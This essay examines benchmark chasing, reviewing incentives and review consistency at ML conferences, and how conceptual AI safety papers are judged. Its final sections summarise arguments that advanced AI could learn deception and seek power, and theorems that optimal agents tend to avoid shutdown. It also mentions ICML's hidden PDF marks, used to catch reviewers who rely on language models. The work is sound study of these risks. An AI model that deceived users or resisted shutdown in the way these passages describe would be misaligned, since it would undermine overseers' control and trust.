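Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to complicated new network designs but that came from better tuning. When Melis and colleagues tuned the competing designs equally, the best was the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997. A 2009 study of search systems had similarly found that researchers kept reporting improvements over the same weak baselines, and that these improvements added up to little.

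Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that papers introduce several changes at once without an ablation, a test that removes the parts of a method one at a time to see which ones matter. Sometimes a single change produces the whole gain. They don't estimate how common these problems are. They picked the examples themselves, some from their own papers, and they describe their view that the problems are growing as speculation.

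*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed NeurIPS papers from 2017 about learning from tables of data and concluded that complete demonstrations of a method's effectiveness were rare. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 language-processing articles from 2015 to 2021 and judged the use of seeds risky in 48 of them. Half of these 48 relied on a single fixed seed. Risky uses were about as common as safe ones in most years, with no clear improvement over time. The sample included only articles that matched a search about seeds, and articles that never mention seeds may be worse.

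Researchers have a motive to report their best run rather than an average, which makes their method look weaker. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) suggests that fierce competition on standard datasets may encourage this habit. It also accepts that the best result is sometimes the right one to report. If a company trains ten models and uses only the best, that model's result is the relevant one, provided the company measures it on fresh data.

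Even when scores are measured perfectly, which model comes first can depend on the choice of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) studied SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages scores on eight language tasks. They ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Across these rankings, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three places.

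They found the same problem in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed. That model may still suit a user who wants one that is good at everything, but someone who needed a model for just one of those tasks would have picked the wrong one by choosing the best overall score. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, the rankings for single tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order, and some correlations were negative.

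Dehghani and colleagues think that popularity makes this worse. They checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involved comparing pieces of text, which favours certain network designs. A researcher with an unusual design has to compete on tasks that suit existing designs, against models that others have spent years refining. Late in a benchmark's life, researchers may be competing over hundredths of a percentage point. Picking the best score does the most harm then, because the candidates differ so little.

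For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) annotated by hand more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most-cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, noting every property that a sentence presented as desirable. Of these papers, 96% presented performance as desirable, 88% building on past work, 85% quantitative evidence and 77% novelty. Only 15% justified how the project connected to a societal need.

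An earlier version of the study put performance at 87%, and *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) quotes that lower number, but the difference hardly matters to the argument. A paper can praise performance in one sentence and spend the rest on a theorem, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how many papers have a benchmark gain as their main result. The sample also contains only accepted papers that became famous, so it can't show whether performance helped them get accepted.

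The annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, though they agreed well on the overall ranking of values. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the work to other parts of computer science, using a list of ten values that starts with performance and includes understanding and societal implications. Automation allows a larger sample, but Birhane and colleagues found that keyword searches and simple classifiers overcounted the values that are easiest to spot.

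State-of-the-art chasing means choosing and judging research by whether it beats the best published score. Some critics in language processing reserve the term for papers that report a record and contribute little else of lasting value. They partly blame senior researchers for failing to set longer-term goals. A student who needs a paper at the next conference, and has no better guidance, can look up the current records on a website and pick one that seems beatable. The student in Bengio's anecdote is in the same position but gets the idea from a supervisor instead of a leaderboard. This account of how deadlines and benchmarks work together is plausible, but the critics have not measured how many students choose projects this way.

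### The case for shared benchmarks

Without a shared benchmark, the chatbot group could pick its own requests, define refusal in its own way and compare its method with whichever rival performed worst. Dehghani and colleagues describe this in research on recommender systems, where the lack of standard tests lets researchers fit the test to the model. With a common set of 400 requests, anyone with the chatbot can repeat the measurement, and the next group can start from the best existing method instead of arguing about whether it works. The cases of false progress also support benchmarks, since Melis and colleagues could overturn years of claimed improvements only because the earlier papers had used tests that others could run again.

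Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), has made the fullest recent defence of benchmarks. According to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), Hardt sees them as machine learning's version of the philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule" of modern science, that researchers must settle their disputes by empirical tests. People who disagree on other questions can still compare scores, and a newcomer from another discipline needs no reputation or theory to take part. Hardt also argues that the rankings of models often hold across datasets and tasks.

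Shared tests have also helped fields keep their funding. The linguist Mark Liberman credits them with three decades of nearly continuous US government funding for speech and language technology from the mid-1980s, after a long period in which funders distrusted such work. Charles Wayne, who managed much of that funding, insisted on evaluations that let funders see progress over time. A shared test does not have to be run as a competition. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, forbids participants to advertise their results explicitly, and has used its comparisons to find out which kinds of method work better, as well as which team did best.

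In theory, years of competition on the same test could make its rankings worthless. Dehghani and colleagues explain that someone who sees the scores of *i* earlier models on a test of *N* examples can use them to inflate a new score by an amount on the order of √(*i*/*N*), without learning anything about the task. With 100 earlier scores and 10,000 examples, that is about ten percentage points, give or take a constant factor.

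Recht and colleagues checked whether anything like this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, by building new test sets that followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Most of the drop came from slight differences between the old and new pictures, and little of it from overuse of the old test. A study of competitions on the website Kaggle also found no significant damage from test reuse in classification contests. Models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, which leaves less independent noise to exploit.

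*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* goes too far when it concludes that rankings are reliable but specific accuracy numbers are "essentially meaningless" because small random fluctuations easily change them. The new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones, which random fluctuations would not produce. But a score depends on the exact test. If the group's two chatbots refused 87% and 80% of the old requests, they might refuse 76% and 68% of a fresh set. The new method would still be better, but anyone who had planned on an 87% refusal rate would be badly wrong.

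Recht and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable when they replaced the pictures but kept the task the same, while *The Benchmark Lottery* found that rankings changed when the tasks did. A benchmark gain therefore usually holds on new questions of a similar kind but often doesn't hold on a different kind. The evidence for stability is also strongest for models trained on the same data, so it applies better to the chatbot group, which can train both methods on one dataset, than to a public leaderboard of commercial chatbots whose makers used different data.

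Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when researchers tuned all the models on the test data, and they want authors to feel free to admit the practice. They also warn that a model tuned on test data has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data. A paper would give its own method this advantage if it tuned the method on test data and compared it with published scores from groups that used validation data. The experiments covered only small benchmarks and a single round of tuning, so they don't show what happens after many groups have tuned on the same test in turn.

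Demanding more checks can also delay useful results. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the paper that started the deep learning boom by winning on ImageNet. It combined several techniques without an ablation, and later work showed that some of them were unnecessary. But the gain was so large, and the experiments required so many resources, that an ablation was perhaps not worth waiting for. Readers could be sure that something in the paper worked without knowing which part.

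### Changes in practice

The conferences now ask directly about statistical error. When NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of papers, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). The organisers found this surprising, since for 87% of papers, authors saw value in clearly defining their metrics and statistics. By 2024, the checklist included a question about whether a paper reported suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance.

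*STRABLE* (2026), which compares methods for tables that contain text, answers the same question by citing 95% confidence intervals for its average scores. Under the accompanying guidelines, a paper should include error bars at least for the experiments that support its main claims and explain how they were calculated.

A checklist can't ensure that error bars measure the relevant variation. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a submission whose checklist answer only listed the figures and appendices with error bars. The language model checking the answer took this as a sign that the submission followed the guidelines. An error bar based on the sample of requests doesn't include the variation between seeds, and neither it nor an error bar across seeds accounts for variants that a group tried but didn't report.

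Some makers of benchmarks have begun to measure how well their tests separate models. *MÖVE* (2026) does this for 39 language models on tasks for German public authorities. One model was clearly the best at summarising documents, but 16 were statistically tied for first at answering questions. In the question-answering ranking, only two of the 38 neighbouring pairs (5.3%) had confidence intervals that did not overlap. Non-overlap is a strict criterion, so some of the other pairs may also differ, but ranking the models from 1 to 39 on this task would suggest far more precision than the data support.

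*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical correction for the winner's curse when each new attempt on a benchmark depends on earlier scores. The correction can make a reported score more accurate, but it can't fix a benchmark that has become too easy. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, cites a survey of 3,765 benchmarks that found top models quickly getting close to the highest possible score. On GLUE, models overtook non-expert humans within a year. Test questions also leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory.

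The rules are stricter than in 2018, and better tools are available. *MedForge-RSI* and *Phantom Gains* both treat a second and third seed as part of the result. But these are two papers by people who care about the problem, so they are weak evidence about the average paper at NeurIPS.

### When a gain is good evidence

The chatbot group can make its seven-point gain convincing without advanced statistics. It can give the earlier method as much tuning and computing power as its own, train each method five times with new seeds, and score all ten chatbots on requests it has not used before. If the methods were equally good, the new one would win all five pairwise comparisons only once in 32 times. An ablation could then show which part of the method produces the gain. The group should also state how many variants it tried, because readers can't get that number from a results table and need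 it to estimate how much the winner's curse inflated the gain.

These checks might take a couple of weeks, about as long as the 12 days a group could save by cutting its last experiments to meet the NeurIPS deadline. The deadline and the winner's curse therefore reinforce each other, because the group that most needs to repeat its runs may have no time left to do so.

When a method beats the previous record by one point, and that score is the best of many variants, each run once and compared with an untuned baseline, the result is poor evidence that the method is better at anything. A seven-point gain that passes all the checks is good evidence that the method makes chatbots refuse more requests like those in the benchmark. Whether it makes them safer depends on what the benchmark measures, and running more seeds can't settle that. A reviewer with five or six papers to read can't rerun the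 experiments and has to judge the gain from what the authors choose to report.

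## What reviewers are told and what they reward

None of the three conferences requires a paper to beat the best published score, and ICLR comes closest to telling reviewers so outright. In its 2026 guide, ICLR says that falling short of the best published score is not "by itself" a reason to reject a paper, which can still demonstrate new and relevant knowledge. Under that wording, reviewers can still count a mediocre score alongside other weaknesses. They may ask for extra experiments, but only limited ones that test results already in the paper. Authors don't have to compare their method with anything published in the two months before the deadline, or with work that exists only as a preprint.

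ICML's 2026 instructions have no such rule about state-of-the-art results. Reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. For soundness, they judge whether theory or experiments support the claims, separately from impact, so a modest result can still be sound. For significance, they consider whether even small improvements could "unlock new directions or provide practical utility". Originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method".

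ICML's overall-score scale puts more weight on experiments. The top score is for papers with "strong evaluation", among other virtues, and the scale gives "weak evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject. ICML doesn't define evaluation, so reviewers can take it to mean a table of benchmark scores without breaking any rule. ICML's standard for area chairs doesn't mention scores. They should accept papers that are technically sound, well written, not redundant and useful to at least some of the community.

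NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality by whether a paper is technically sound and complete and supports its claims. New insight from evaluating existing methods counts as originality and is "equally valuable". But one of the five questions under significance is whether the paper addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work". "Better" could mean more efficient or easier to understand, and a paper can also be significant because it advances knowledge. However, a reviewer can answer that question in seconds by checking which method has the highest score in the results table.

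### The five contribution types at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced contribution types in 2026 to encourage a wider range of papers in its main track. Authors choose one of five:

| Contribution type | Main contribution | Guidance on comparisons with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything not covered below; most submissions | Reviewers consider whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work |
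| Theory | Mathematical analysis and proofs | No need to beat leading applied methods or to include experiments |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world need | New methods need comparison with machine learning baselines and common alternatives from outside the field |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea too broad to validate in one paper | No specific exemption |
| Negative Results | Understanding a negative result | No specific exemption |

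Reviewers fill in the same form for all five types and change only how they interpret the criteria. Neither reviewers nor authors can change the type after submission.

Only the Theory guidance expressly exempts papers from having to beat leading methods. Under the Use-Inspired guidance, reviewers should welcome datasets from outside the common benchmarks if they suit the application. A safety group working with a hospital could therefore test its method on the hospital's own cases, but would still need baselines.

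The chatbot group would presumably choose General. Another group might run experiments to find out why chatbots refuse some harmful requests and answer others, without proposing a better method. It would probably have to choose General too. NeurIPS has such papers in mind, since one of its two examples of a General paper is *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), an experimental study of training small parts of a neural network on their own. A reviewer might still ask the second group for a higher refusal rate. The group could quote the General guidance on the value of new insight into existing methods, but General papers have no express exemption like the one for Theory papers.

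### Shortcuts in reviews

The best-known account of why reviewers ask for higher benchmark scores anyway comes from natural language processing. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that conferences give reviewers an impossible task. Reviewers must pick the best quarter of submissions, although quality does not drop clearly at that point and the papers may be too different to compare. Reviewers therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as checking whether a method beats the state of the art, or marking a paper down because its solution looks too simple or its topic too narrow.

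Rogers and Augenstein also suspect that reviewers replace "how good is this paper?" with an easier question, such as "are there any obvious ways to improve this paper?" Critics suspect safety researchers of the same kind of substitution. As evidence, Rogers and Augenstein cite the 2020 acceptance rates at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, which were 24.6% for long papers and 16.7% for short ones. Short papers contain fewer experiments, so reviewers can more easily think of something missing. But the short papers may have been weaker on average. Rogers and Augenstein didn't analyse a sample of reviews, and their argument rests mostly on experience in language processing. They don't discuss safety papers.

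ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, now gives reviewers a list of common problems to check for in their own reviews. One is objecting that a paper's results do not surpass the state of the art. According to the list, state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and their absence matters only if the authors claimed them. The list also includes dismissing a result because it is negative, asking for one more experiment, and asking for a comparison with a "closed" model, such as a commercial chatbot that outsiders know little about.

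These objections are sometimes justified. Under the guidelines, a reviewer may insist on an extra experiment if the paper's claim depends on it, but must explain why. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report common faults in reviews to the area chair. The list is good evidence that the organisers have seen these objections repeatedly, though it has no figures for how often reviewers make them.

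Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview*, examined 684 reviews of 476 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2022. Using GPT-4, they found 1,776 passages in the weaknesses sections that might dismiss a paper on superficial grounds. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 of these, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements. The most common superficial objection was a request for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by unsupported complaints about novelty and complaints about the language.

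Because GPT-4 chose the passages, the study can't show what share of reviews contain such objections. In a check of 100 passages, about a quarter were not superficial. The annotators also found the categories hard to apply. Their agreement was 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 after two rounds of improvement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Requests for extra experiments include more than demands for a higher benchmark score. For example, a reviewer who wants to know whether a chatbot still refuses reworded requests is also asking for an experiment. The study covers only language processing and doesn't separate out safety papers.

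Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether labelling the superficial passages in a review helps people improve it. Two pairs of doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews, and only one pair saw the labels. Judges found that pair's versions more constructive than the originals in 85% of comparisons, and more constructive than the other pair's in 70%. This suggests that some superficial objections are habits that people can correct once someone points them out, although the students were revising other people's reviews and may have been less attached to the objections than the original reviewers.

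ICLR's public reviews are a natural place to look for a preference for benchmark gains. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that higher ratings in these reviews went with longer strengths sections and shorter weaknesses sections. More confident reviewers tended to write more about weaknesses and give lower ratings. But the length of a section doesn't show whether the reviewer objected to a low benchmark score or a muddled definition.

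There is therefore good evidence that reviewers in a neighbouring field often ask for more experiments without saying why. The claim that benchmark gains get papers better review scores is still mostly anecdotal, because none of these studies compares similar papers with larger and smaller gains. The studies also give no separate figures for safety papers.

### How often two committees agree

If reviewers all applied the same standard, two committees reading the same paper would nearly always reach the same decision. The NeurIPS program chairs tested this in 2014 by sending a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment, and submitting authors learned of it only just before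 receiving their reviews.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes that each committee accepted papers at random at the average rate of 22.7%. The probability that exactly one of them would accept a given paper is then 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. They agreed on most papers, usually by both rejecting them, but a paper accepted by one committee had only an even chance of being accepted by the other.

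Rogers and Augenstein put the disagreement in 2014 at 57% of papers, which can't be right, because random decisions would have produced only 37.5%. The figure to use is 43 of 166 papers, or about 26%.

The 2021 experiment also gives an idea of a rejected paper's chances if its authors resubmit it unchanged. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 22.7% for the average paper.

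Making the conference more selective would probably not make its decisions more consistent. If the 2021 committees had accepted only the papers they recommended for oral or "spotlight" presentation, one would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. At the ordinary threshold, many disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues left out disagreements where an area chair had marked the decision as easily reversible.

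Careless reviewing explains only part of the disagreement. In a simulation based on the 2014 data, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* traces the disagreement to reviewers' subjective judgements. In about a third of cases in 2021, even co-authors, who presumably know their papers well, disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. ICLR seems similarly noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in its decisions from 2017 to 2025, and the simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did at NeurIPS in 2021.

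With this much noise, a benchmark gain can't come close to guaranteeing acceptance, but reviewers could still favor papers that have one. Suppose half of all papers have a benchmark gain, and committees accept 30% of these and 20% of the others, with chance deciding everything else. Two committees would disagree on 37% of papers, compared with 37.5% if they ignored benchmark gains. A preference that raised a paper's chances by half would therefore barely show up in a consistency experiment, though a researcher who wrote many papers would have good reason to care about it.

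Both experiments sampled submissions of every kind, and neither has separate results for safety papers. The closest evidence is how reviewers flagged papers for ethical concerns in 2021. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced less than one shared paper on average, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but they still disagreed about most of the flagged papers.

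Review scores may also miss qualities that authors can see. At ICML 2023, 1,342 authors with several submissions ranked their own papers. According to ICML, the papers that authors ranked highest received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' first choice. Some of these matches would happen by chance, because an author with two submissions would pick the more successful one half the time by luck. The organisers of ICML think that authors have a better sense of conceptual depth and long-term promise. They may be right, but researchers also cite papers for useful software or a popular method, so citations don't show that reviewers undervalued the ideas.

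### Why a score makes an easy objection

In 2026, ICML gave reviewers about four weeks to read their five or six papers, and ICLR allowed just over three weeks for reviewing. Reviewers are unpaid and usually have a full-time job and their own research to do. Area chairs are under pressure too. Mao had to use weekend time to handle 16 papers.

Many reviewers also read papers outside their own field. ACL Rolling Review says that qualified reviewers are especially hard to find for very novel or unusual work, and that even a large subfield can run short of them if it is growing fast. AI safety probably has this shortage. A reviewer who has never studied deception in chatbots may struggle to judge a new definition of it, but can easily see that a benchmark score of 87 is higher than one of 80.

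ACL Rolling Review warns that reviewers tend to compare a submission with a "prototype" paper from their own subfield. If their prototype is a long paper full of experiments, anything else may look incomplete. Rogers and Augenstein similarly argue that papers with new ideas are harder to judge than papers with clear predecessors and a leaderboard.

The rules against careless reviewing might even encourage demands for comparisons. Conferences want specific criticism, and ICLR can reject the papers of a reviewer who writes poor reviews and ignores a warning. ACL Rolling Review's advice on being specific includes a model comment that a method should be compared with "recent methods X, Y and Z". A reviewer can name three missing baselines in one sentence that nobody can call vague, but a reviewer who thinks the benchmark measures the wrong thing has to make an argument, and the authors may dispute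 every step. This is a guess about incentives, and the effect of these rules on what reviewers write has not been tested.

### When a comparison is a fair request

Reviewers may also ask for comparisons because a paper claims that its method is better. Lipton and Steinhardt collected cases in which the apparent improvement came from better tuning, and a reviewer who demands equal tuning for the baseline is trying to prevent this. If the chatbot group claims to have the best way of training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a comparison with the strongest alternative.

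ICLR's guide includes two past reviews as models, and they fit this explanation fairly well. Both are of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The favourable reviewer wants results from more test environments and a comparison of running time with two established methods. In the unfavourable review, the four main reasons for rejection are that the method lacks justification, the paper doesn't show that its problem exists, the experiments are unclear, and the writing is imprecise, not that the results fall short of a record.

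That reviewer notices that an established method did better on the video game Pong, but is mainly concerned that the authors may not have tuned the same method for the other tasks, where it did worse. The reviewer also complains that the authors ran too few repetitions and that most of the differences were not statistically significant. These objections would make it harder to publish a meaningless benchmark gain. But ICLR chose the reviews as good examples, so they are poor evidence about the typical reviewer.

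The two explanations lead to different predictions. If reviewers only want support for claims, they should ask for comparisons only when authors claim to have a better method. If they are using a shortcut, they should also ask for comparisons from the group that only wants to explain why chatbots refuse some requests. ACL Rolling Review uses this distinction when it tells reviewers to justify a request for an extra experiment by the claim the experiment would test.

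NeurIPS now has area chairs write a first assessment before authors reply, which could help the chairs enforce the distinction. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, which explains these assessments, lists "an important missing baseline" as an example of a critical concern, and an extra experiment that the area chair considers irrelevant as an example of one that authors can safely ignore. This gives the second group some protection from a reviewer who wants a higher refusal rate, as long as the area chair agrees that the request is irrelevant. But area chairs may share the reviewers' habits.

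Unjustified requests for experiments were common in Purkayastha and colleagues' sample, which suggests that reviewers do sometimes ask for experiments as a shortcut. But a request can be reasonable even when the reviewer gives no reason, perhaps because the reason seems obvious to people in the field. The annotators read the reviews without the papers, so they couldn't always tell whether a request was reasonable. A proper test would compare each request with what the paper claims, or send reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in the benchmark score. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think both explanations are true of some reviews, in unknown proportions.

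Even fair requests from reviewers could draw researchers toward benchmark gains. The chatbot group knows months in advance that reviewers will want a comparison with the best earlier methods on a familiar benchmark, so it can have the results ready. A group with an unusual question has more trouble predicting which evidence will satisfy its reviewers, and may not have time to produce that evidence after they ask for it.

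### Reviewers who use AI

In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of large language models. Policy A banned it. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. To catch violations, Mao explains, ICML put hidden marks in the submitted PDFs that would make a language model add certain phrases to a review. One of the 16 papers in Mao's batch was rejected because one of its authors had broken these rules as a reviewer.

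ICML assigned some of the policies at random, which let Kim and colleagues compare their effects. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), Policy B made reviews between 5.5% and 7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of reviewers who chose to use AI with those who didn't. It suggests that limited use of AI doesn't make reviewers much harsher or kinder on average.

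The average could have stayed the same even if AI helped papers with benchmark gains and hurt others by the same amount. Letting reviewers use a language model to search for related work might have this effect, since each additional method it finds is another baseline they can ask for. The trial also can't show the effect of handing the whole review to a language model, because both policies banned that.

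Gusev's own study tests whether reviewers of the same paper still find different problems. It covers 299,168 reviews from ICLR 2020 through ICLR 2027, and reviews from other venues. A language model listed the problems in each review and matched those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. Gusev then calculated the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they shared by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems and another eight, with one in common, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%.

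At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Gusev also ran an AI-text detector on the reviews. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap rose among unflagged reviews too, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so detected AI use can't account for the whole change.

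The study doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a language model had only polished. Language models extracted and matched the problems and wrote all of the study's code and text. Gusev compared several models and found a rise between 2026 and 2027 with each, though the models could share the same errors.

Greater overlap could hurt a paper that departs from what reviewers expect. If three reviewers each ask for the same missing baseline, the area chair may take this as three independent judgements when it is closer to one. It is unclear whether AI makes that request more common. Gusev reports that Wu and colleagues found that AI-assisted ICLR reviews mention originality less often. In a sample of ICLR reviews, Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of criticisms based on a paper's appendix rose from 11.3% to 27.6% between the 2026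 and 2027 conferences. Appendices often contain extra experiments, so both findings would fit a shift of attention from ideas to experimental detail. But a reviewer can also criticise an appendix for a faulty proof or a missing definition, and neither finding is specifically about safety papers.

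## How conceptual safety papers fare in review

Reviewers of a conceptual paper have no score to compare with a baseline. The student from the earlier example, who wants to define what counts as a chatbot deceiving its user, would have nine pages to persuade at least three reviewers that the definition is useful.

### Definitions, theorems, positions and surveys

Suppose the student proposes that a chatbot deceives a user when it gives an answer because that answer will make the user believe something false. This separates deception from honest mistakes, and a paper that mainly offers and defends the distinction is a conceptual paper. If its main result were a proof, say that any chatbot rewarded for pleasing users will sometimes deceive them under this definition, it would be a theory paper. If it argued instead that companies should test chatbots for deception before releasing them, it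 would be a position paper. If it only collected and compared other people's definitions, it would be a survey.

Papers often mix these kinds. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could surpass people at many critical tasks. They argue that if developers train it the way they train today's most capable models, it could learn to act deceptively to earn higher reward, form goals that carry over beyond its training, and seek power to pursue those goals. They also review evidence for these tendencies, as a survey would, and later called the work a position paper. But NeurIPS and ICML define position papers as arguments about what should be done, and Ngo and colleagues mainly argue about what could happen and why. Their paper is therefore a borderline case, closest to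 a conceptual paper.

NeurIPS has published examples of how it would sort such cases. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines what it means for an algorithm to treat individuals fairly and gives a method for achieving it. NeurIPS says the main track would be reasonable, but it would put the paper in its Evaluations & Datasets track because the main contribution is a new fairness metric. It would put a paper arguing that ordinary probabilistic modelling is enough for questions of cause and effect in the position track, because that paper offers a view of how to frame the subject and no new procedure. The student's definition could therefore fit at least three tracks, depending on whether it comes with a proof, a measurement or a recommendation.

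### A charge of speculation

ICML seems to have rejected the paper by Ngo and colleagues before ICLR accepted it. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a sympathetic essay, says the reviewers liked the paper but the chair overruled them because it was "too speculative". *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum that mocks the online community where much early writing on AI safety appeared, identifies the conference as ICML. It must have been ICML 2023, the only ICML held between the paper's first appearance and its acceptance by ICLR.

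This account comes largely from the authors, since the thread links to Ngo's own posts about the rejection and the essay may depend on them too. It is plausible because chairs at these conferences do overrule favourable reviews. The thread dismisses the fear of an AI catastrophe as a religious myth inspired by science fiction, so some readers clearly rejected the whole subject, but nothing suggests that the chair did.

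The authors had expected the objection. By December 2022, before ICML's deadline, their paper included a note defending "pre-formal conjectures", meaning claims about things researchers cannot yet define exactly. If the submitted version included this note, the chair was not persuaded.

ICLR accepted the paper as a poster for its 2024 conference. By then the abstract had changed. The 2022 abstract opened with the prospect of AGI in the coming decades and warned that without substantial effort such systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests. The abstract of the ICLR version (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) starts with what deep learning can already do, describes the AGI systems as "hypothetical", and presents the paper as an examination of a technical difficulty. The central claim about deception, goals and power is nearly the same in both.

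The more cautious framing may have helped, particularly against a charge of speculation. But the paper also had different reviewers and a different chair. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed that a second committee accepts some rejected papers without any changes, and a rejected paper with favourable reviews presumably has better odds than most. The subject had also become more respectable, as GPT-4 had come out between the two submissions and more researchers were publicly discussing the risks of advanced AI. It isn't possible to tell from the two decisions which of these made the difference.

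### A theorem about seeking power

A formal paper on part of the same subject did much better. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines whether an intelligent agent would try to gain power regardless of the goal its designers gave it. NeurIPS accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction above an ordinary poster.

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, simple mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. The researchers proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

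To see why, suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states. One state is being switched off, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. If it maximises its average reward over an endless future, it will go to whichever state has the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 different orders, and being switched off gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the optimal policy is to stay on. If an agent that stays on could reach 99 states instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

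Reviewers can check a proof like this without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they have more trouble checking whether the theorem applies to real systems. The assumption that every order of rewards counts equally is harmless in the example, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical that theorems of this kind support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

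In May 2023 Turner also criticized the theory, in a note he added to his earlier post on it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do when developers train a system. The note is about the post, not the conference paper, but the criticism applies to any result that depends on the same picture.

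NeurIPS accepted Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. It considers a range of ways to make decisions, including random ones, and identifies a weaker condition that is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. Roughly, the condition is that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent toward many different outcomes.

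Formal work therefore improved the idea in one respect, by stating the assumptions exactly enough for someone to find the weak one and replace it. It is harder to say whether formality won over the reviewers. Turner's paper and Ngo's went to different conferences in different years, and the theorem covers only a small part of what Ngo and colleagues claim. It doesn't address whether training would produce deception, for example. If Ngo and colleagues had claimed only what they could prove, the ICML chair might have accepted their paper, but it would have been much less informative.

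### A position paper at ICML

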